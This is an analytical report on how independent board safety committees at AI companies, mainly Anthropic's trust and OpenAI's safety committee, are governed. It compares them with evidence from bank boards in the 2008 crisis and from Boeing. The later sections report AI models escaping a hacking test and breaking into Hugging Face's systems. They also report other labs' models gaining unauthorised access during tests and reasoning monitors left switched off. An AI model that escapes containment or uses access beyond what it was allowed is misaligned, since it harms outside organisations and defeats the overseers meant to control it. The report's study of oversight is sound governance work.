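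It could matter more for the safety and risk committee. A nominating committee often recommends which directors should serve on other committees. If Anthropic's does, its president can help decide who reviews the work of the company she helps run. She could weaken that review without picking a loyalist, by preferring busy people who ask few questions. There is no evidence that she has done this, and Anthropic could remove the doubt by letting the trustees, or the directors they appoint, choose the safety committee's members.

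### Who can override the trust?

Critics have asked this since the trust began. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had acknowledged "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later identified the required voting thresholds in the company's charter but said most of the same concerns remained.

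Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter, who dislike OpenAI's self-appointed guardians, saw the same provisions as a strength. According to Fortune (2026), they judged Anthropic's model better because a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust. Investors could therefore stop trustees who became incompetent or wasted the company's money. Whether this power protects the company or weakens its oversight depends on whether one expects the trustees or the investors to misbehave.

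By September 2026, the charter no longer let shareholders convert the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. Loops inferred that any power to dismantle the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which was still secret. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, complained that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus.

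The listing changed who could threaten the trust. Public shareholders have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so even a hostile buyer who bought every Class A share on the market could not outvote the founders if they voted together. The founders now protect the trustees from investors, but they are also the biggest threat to the trustees.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote on such questions through their Class E shares, which they lose if they join a rival.

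Requiring the employees' support is a real check. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because they worry about AI, and employees know more about the company's models than most shareholders do. A founder who wanted to make the trust powerless in order to launch something dangerous might have trouble winning their votes.

But employees can also be loyal to their leaders, as OpenAI's were in 2023. They work for the founders and may own shares whose price depends on the next launch. The most likely dispute would follow a decision by the trust to remove directors or a popular chief executive, and the founders would present the vote as a way to rescue the company from four or five outsiders, not as a vote on safety. OpenAI's employees got their way without the formal vote that Anthropic's would have.

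### Who can enforce the mission?

The trust can replace directors who neglect safety, but outsiders have much less recourse if the trustees neglect it. The trustees choose one another, and Anthropic has no known agreement like the ones OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

Going public has made it far easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and public benefit. Before the listing, they needed to own 2% of the shares, which would cost $30 billion at a company value of $1.5 trillion. Now they need only $2 million worth, which a small charity or a few worried employees could buy.

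They would probably lose, because Delaware's courts defer heavily to directors. A lawsuit might still uncover documents showing what Narasimhan and Liddell knew about a model and when. Shareholders who care only about profit can also sue over the same balance, so directors could face complaints about too much caution as well as too little.

### Is founder control a protection or a threat?

Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate the trustees from financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who advised Anthropic, made a similar case in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, calling the trust an innovative attempt to make sure that AI develops safely. The prospectus also argues for the founders, describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

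The argument is sound for investors. A fund manager who wants a model released this quarter can complain to Anthropic but cannot vote anyone off its board. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put growing pressure on the company's unusual structure. The founders' share should help that structure survive.

Pressure from rivals is different, because the founders feel it themselves. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus Describes AI that helps to improve itself as the core of the business plan, and the company warns there that it will lose to its competitors without it. A founder who believes that a less careful company will win the race has a reason to hurry that insulation from investors does not remove.

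Some critics focus on the founders' role in selecting the first trustees. This criticism is losing force because the trustees choose new members, and each one weakens the link to the founders. Bernanke and Stubbs joined in 2026. The founders' influence can still persist, since people tend to choose successors they agree with. Frazier raised a broader worry, calling it "a gamble of sorts" to rest such important decisions on the character of five people.

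The founders may also outlast the trustees. Their share has no fixed end date and can survive until only three of them remain, whereas individual trustees change every year or two. In the long run the trust has the advantage, because its share never expires. When the founders' share expires, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders will need longer to replace them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. The trust will therefore be strongest after the founders have gone, but the riskiest decisions about AI may come well before then.

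### Meta and SpaceX

Other technology companies give their founders more power with fewer conditions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls more than half of the company's votes with less than 15% of its shares, according to Weinberg. SpaceX gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before it listed in June 2026.

Zuckerberg could replace every member of a Meta safety committee at the next election of directors, even if they were all outsiders with no shares in the company and no business with it. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei cannot remove Narasimhan or Liddell in this way, even with the support of the other six founders. Meta and SpaceX both signed the White House accord, which includes a plan for an independent committee. If "independent" refers only to the members' own jobs and investments, both companies could comply without protecting their committees from the executive each is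 most likely to anger.

### Independence from people who are not on the committee

A committee can be independent of outsiders who control the company only if those outsiders cannot, on their own, change its members, its powers or the information it receives.

Anthropic's committee is most independent in how its members are chosen. The trust appointed Narasimhan and Liddell to the board, and the founders would need the employees' help to take away its power to appoint directors. The committee's information comes mostly from staff who report to the founders, but directors must be shown internal criticism of risk reports, which makes bad news harder to hide.

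The committee's weak point is its powers. If its two members decided that a model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade Dario Amodei or the rest of the board. Amodei may be easy to persuade, since he announced a pause in the release of new advanced models less than two weeks after the listing. But a safety committee is most useful under a chief executive who would not have announced such a pause.

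The board could give the committee the right to halt a launch, which OpenAI's committee already has. It could also take away whatever authority the committee has now. The trust's directors can be sure of winning either vote only if there are four of them and they all agree. The trustees' most useful step would therefore be to fill the empty seat, preferably with someone who can interpret a model's test results.

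## Do independent committees make safer decisions?

Keeping executives and investors off a board safety committee should make it more willing to halt a dangerous launch. Banks offer the most evidence on whether independent directors reduce risk in practice, because hundreds of banks with different boards went through the same financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. Those with more independent boards generally did no better than the rest, and by some measures did worse. Banks did better when their risk managers had more authority and a direct line to the board.

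### Bank boards in the financial crisis

In *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (2012), David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos compared the boards of 296 large financial firms in 30 countries before the crisis with the firms' share returns during it. After adjusting for other differences between firms, they found that those with more independent boards had worse returns.

This was partly because these firms raised more capital during the crisis by selling new shares. New capital makes a bank safer, but much of the benefit goes to its lenders, who are then more likely to be repaid.

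Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz (2012), in *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe*, studied about 160 large banks from July 2007 to December 2008. They rated boards as more "shareholder-friendly" if they had features that investors usually regard as good practice, including independence. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards had significantly worse share returns. These banks had been no less risky than others before the crisis, and they cut their lending more during it. Banks that relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets also did badly.

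Neither result suggests that independent directors restrained their banks before the crisis.

### Expert directors and powerful risk officers

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found that American banks took more risk before the crisis when more of their independent directors had a background in finance. These banks did slightly better while markets were rising and much worse once the crisis came. The findings count against the idea that independent directors allowed too much risk because they did not understand what their banks were buying.

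They found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts. They argue that the experts understood the risks and supported taking them because shareholders stood to gain. If so, adding AI experts to a safety committee could make it more willing to take risks, unless its members also have a duty to people outside the company, as OpenAI's do.

The results on risk officers' reporting lines are more encouraging. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Board independence was mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

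Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) used a better measure of danger in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They scored the risk management of about 70 of the largest American bank holding companies. The score covered the risk officer's seniority, the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Companies with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses. The link with extreme losses also held from 1995 to 2010.

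A committee without such an officer may achieve less. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), by Stulz, James Tompkins, Williamson and Zhongxia Ye, found that creating a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. The paper argues that a committee can do its job well without reducing risk. Banks make money by taking risks, so a good committee helps a bank take the amount that suits its shareholders, which may be more than it took before.

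That finding may not apply to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), whose members must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they deal with safety. No bank in these studies is known to have given its directors such a duty.

### Why the bank results are weak evidence

Banks choose their own boards, so a link between independence and losses does not prove that one caused the other. A bank that has taken big risks might recruit respected outsiders to reassure investors. A bank whose risk officer reports to the board may already be more cautious than its competitors, and the reporting line would then be partly a result of that caution.

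Differences between countries can also mislead. Suppose banks in one country have boards that are 80% independent and lose 60% of their value because they own many American mortgages. Banks in another country have boards that are 40% independent and lose 30% because they own few. A researcher who pooled the two countries would find that banks with more independent boards lost twice as much, even if the boards had no effect. Researchers can correct for this by comparing banks within each country, but they cannot correct for differences they cannot measure.

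The crisis was also a single event, so a bank that looked prudent in 2008 because it happened to avoid mortgages might have looked reckless in a crisis that began outside the mortgage market. Stock exchange rules already required most American listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, so studies of American companies mostly compare fairly independent boards with very independent ones.

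Share returns add another problem, because a decision that makes a bank safer can also make its shareholders poorer. Suppose a bank owes lenders $95 billion, and in a year its assets will be worth either $105 billion or $85 billion, with equal probability. It can sell $4 billion of new shares now and keep the money as cash. If investors care only about average results, and buyers of the new shares pay a fair price, the sale has these effects.

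| | No new shares | $4 billion of new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Assets after a good year | $105 billion | $109 billion |
| Assets after a bad year | $85 billion | $89 billion |
| Average repaid to lenders | $90 billion | $92 billion |
| Average value of all shares | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| Average value of the original shares | $5 billion | $3 billion |

The original shareholders lose $2 billion and the lenders gain $2 billion. If the government guarantees the bank's debts, taxpayers gain instead. A study of share returns would count the sale as a failure by the board, although the sale reduced the damage from a collapse.

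An AI safety committee could look bad for the same reason. In the power grid example, a 90-day delay cost shareholders $1 billion and prevented an accident that might have done $200 billion of damage. Because the accident never happened, a study of share prices would record only the loss.

### Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee

Boeing's board created a committee on aircraft safety in August 2019, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. No board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety before. Shareholders sued the directors, and in 2021 a Delaware judge allowed their main claim to proceed, holding that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board made no good-faith effort to monitor safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

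The Aerospace Safety Committee began with three outside directors: Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral, who chaired it; Lynn Good, the chief executive of the power company Duke Energy; and Lawrence Kellner, a former chief executive of Continental Airlines. All three had run dangerous operations, but none had made a career of designing aircraft. In 2021 the committee gained David Joyce, who had led General Electric's jet engine business, and Stayce Harris, a retired air force general and airline pilot.

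Boeing also set up an internal safety organisation that reported to both senior managers and the committee. The committee had outside members, relevant experience and a direct line to safety staff.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel during repairs and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the work. The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers.

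Seven weeks after the accident, an expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees over safety. It also found that some employees feared retaliation for raising concerns. The FAA stopped Boeing from increasing production of the MAX.

Part-time directors could not have spotted four missing bolts, but they could have asked how often factory work went unrecorded and whether mechanics felt able to report it. Direct access to the head of safety helps directors only if that person hears about problems.

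The committee may have prevented other accidents, and nobody knows how Boeing would have fared without it. But four years of oversight by independent directors did not fix the company's factories, and an outside regulator had to step in.

### The delays at OpenAI

The best public evidence that OpenAI's committee changes decisions is the testimony of Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, in Elon Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that its requests for more data before a final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

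Kolter testified under oath, which makes his account more reliable than a press release. But OpenAI was a defendant and had an interest in showing that its nonprofit's oversight worked. His published testimony does not identify the models, the dangers or the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee prevented serious harm or waited a few days for paperwork.

OpenAI's managers may have accepted the delays without pushback because they respect the committee, because the delays did the company little harm, or because they already had doubts of their own. A committee that held up a major launch for 90 days would probably meet more resistance.

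Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. Asking for another test is easier than accusing the chief executive of a bad decision, and it lets the company fix the problem quietly. But committee members must know which test is missing, which Kolter, a machine learning researcher, is well qualified to judge.

OpenAI's most prominent delay, of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, seems to have started with its researchers. Any part the committee played in that decision is not public.

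### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. According to the article's opening, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

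Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. The coalition Not For Private Gain says OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed hacking tests three days later. It also points out that OpenAI was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests.

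It is unknown whether anyone told the committee about any of this before the attack. Its members' independence could not have helped if nobody did. If the committee was told, it has the harder task of explaining why the tests continued.

Managers themselves may not have understood the problem. Not For Private Gain, citing Reuters, says OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and only after Hugging Face made the attack public. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity.

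The committee's best-known power, reviewing models before launch, might not have helped either. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-launch review would not have covered it. The SSC also oversees development, but its exact powers there are not public.

The committee's role after the attack is clearer. OpenAI said the SSC was overseeing the company's review and receiving regular briefings on new security controls that slowed research. The company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Their involvement matters because the committee would find it awkward to oversee a review of whether it had missed something itself.

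Government investigators could ask that instead. By November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They warn that investigators who concentrate on how the models behaved, rather than on what managers decided, could end up making OpenAI's defence for it. An inquiry into managers' decisions would also be more likely to reveal what the directors knew.

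### Who works for the committee?

The SSC's members all work part-time on a very broad subject. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune published, that their work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to run its grants and general operations, but it had no chief executive. The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs.

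PBC employees could still be helping the committee without any announcement, since the contract under which the PBC supplies staff to the Foundation is secret. But they would be less independent if they expected to return to jobs under the managers whose work they had been checking.

The committee also relies on safety teams inside the company, some of which changed during the summer. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. According to Not For Private Gain, the head of safety systems also announced his departure a few days before the Hugging Face attack. Even if the work continued without a break, the committee had to get to know new people at a bad time.

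### The letter from three dismissed employees

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

A week later they published a letter to the SSC, to the Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI employees, and to a body called the Mission Advisory Council. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to do three things:

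- Keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company.
- Avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor.
- Let safety researchers raise concerns openly, and set out clearly how they may work with outside groups.

OpenAI, however, said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

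The employees dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He considered that communication part of his job. Wang said she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes of opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that models can still be monitored. He said senior people at OpenAI knew about this work, and he believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

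Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing OpenAI's evidence. A company has to protect its secrets, and an AI company's secrets can be dangerous if they leak. But even justified dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up if nobody explains which rule the three broke. Private sessions with the committee would be of little use if employees were afraid to speak in them.

The SSC is in a good position to investigate because its members could see confidential evidence without publishing it. The committee is not known to have replied publicly. Bank regulators give directors a say over the dismissal of the top risk manager, but a similar rule for the head of safety would not have protected these three, who held more junior jobs.

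OpenAI has partly met the letter's request about auditors. In November it announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". The programme looks narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised independent evaluators in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

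OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. But an employee with a complaint about managers would have good reason to hesitate if the company had to know about the conversation first.

### What companies promise on paper

OpenAI looks better in a comparison of company documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% on the criterion of having a board risk committee.

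Most companies scored badly on independent checks of every kind. The median score for risk governance overall was 20%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. A company that copied the best published practice on each point of risk governance would have scored 75%, so better rules were possible.

The study scored companies on their written commitments, without checking whether they kept them or judging how well they would work. A company could therefore score well for a committee that never met, or poorly because its policy left out a good committee.

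OpenAI's later conduct did not match its documents. Its Preparedness Framework promises a review at least once a year, and an update before any model reaches the "Critical" level of danger. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking without having updated the framework since April 2025. In August the company said it would add safeguards and revise the document. The SSC oversees the framework, so it shares some responsibility for the delay.

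The scores do not predict which companies have accidents either. Anthropic had the highest overall mark, 34%, but a low one for its board committee. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. Three companies are too few to show whether a board committee makes any difference.

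### Independence, expertise, information and power

A committee can stop a dangerous launch only if it learns of the danger, understands it, is willing to act, and has the power to do so. Independence mainly affects willingness, so it can do little good if any of the other conditions is missing.

Suppose a committee has a 30% chance of learning about a serious danger. If it learns of the danger, it has an 80% chance of understanding it. If it understands the danger, it has a 70% chance of voting to halt the launch, and that vote has a 90% chance of taking effect. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the committee's chance of stopping the launch. The table shows how that chance changes if the company improves one condition at a time.

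| Change | Learns | Understands | Votes to halt | Halt takes effect | Stops the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 15% |
| Fully independent members | 30% | 80% | 100% | 90% | 22% |
| Fully expert members | 30% | 100% | 70% | 90% | 19% |
| Unquestioned power to halt | 30% | 80% | 70% | 100% | 17% |
| Twice the chance of learning | 60% | 80% | 70% | 90% | 30% |

With these invented figures, better information helps most because it is the least common of the four conditions. A committee that heard about everything but always sided with the chief executive would gain far more from new members than from better information. The conditions also affect one another, since a chief executive may tell a stricter committee less.

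The evidence suggests that information is often the weakest of the four. Banks did better when risk officers had authority and reported to the board. Boeing's committee had outside members and access to safety staff, but problems on the factory floor persisted. At OpenAI, two employees' warnings reached executives but led to no new safeguards, and nobody has shown that the warnings reached the SSC.

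Power seems to come next. The committee's two formal delays show that it can affect a launch it reviews. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, where the committee's powers are much less clear. Expertise helps a committee ask for the right evidence, but the bank experts' record suggests that expertise can encourage risk when directors serve shareholders.

Independence can still matter. The bank studies mostly examined directors who were independent of managers but owed their loyalty to shareholders. They did not examine a committee with a duty to the public and no financial interest in a product launch. Independence should matter most when everyone on the committee understands the danger and the chief executive wants to launch anyway. There is no public record of OpenAI's committee facing that choice.
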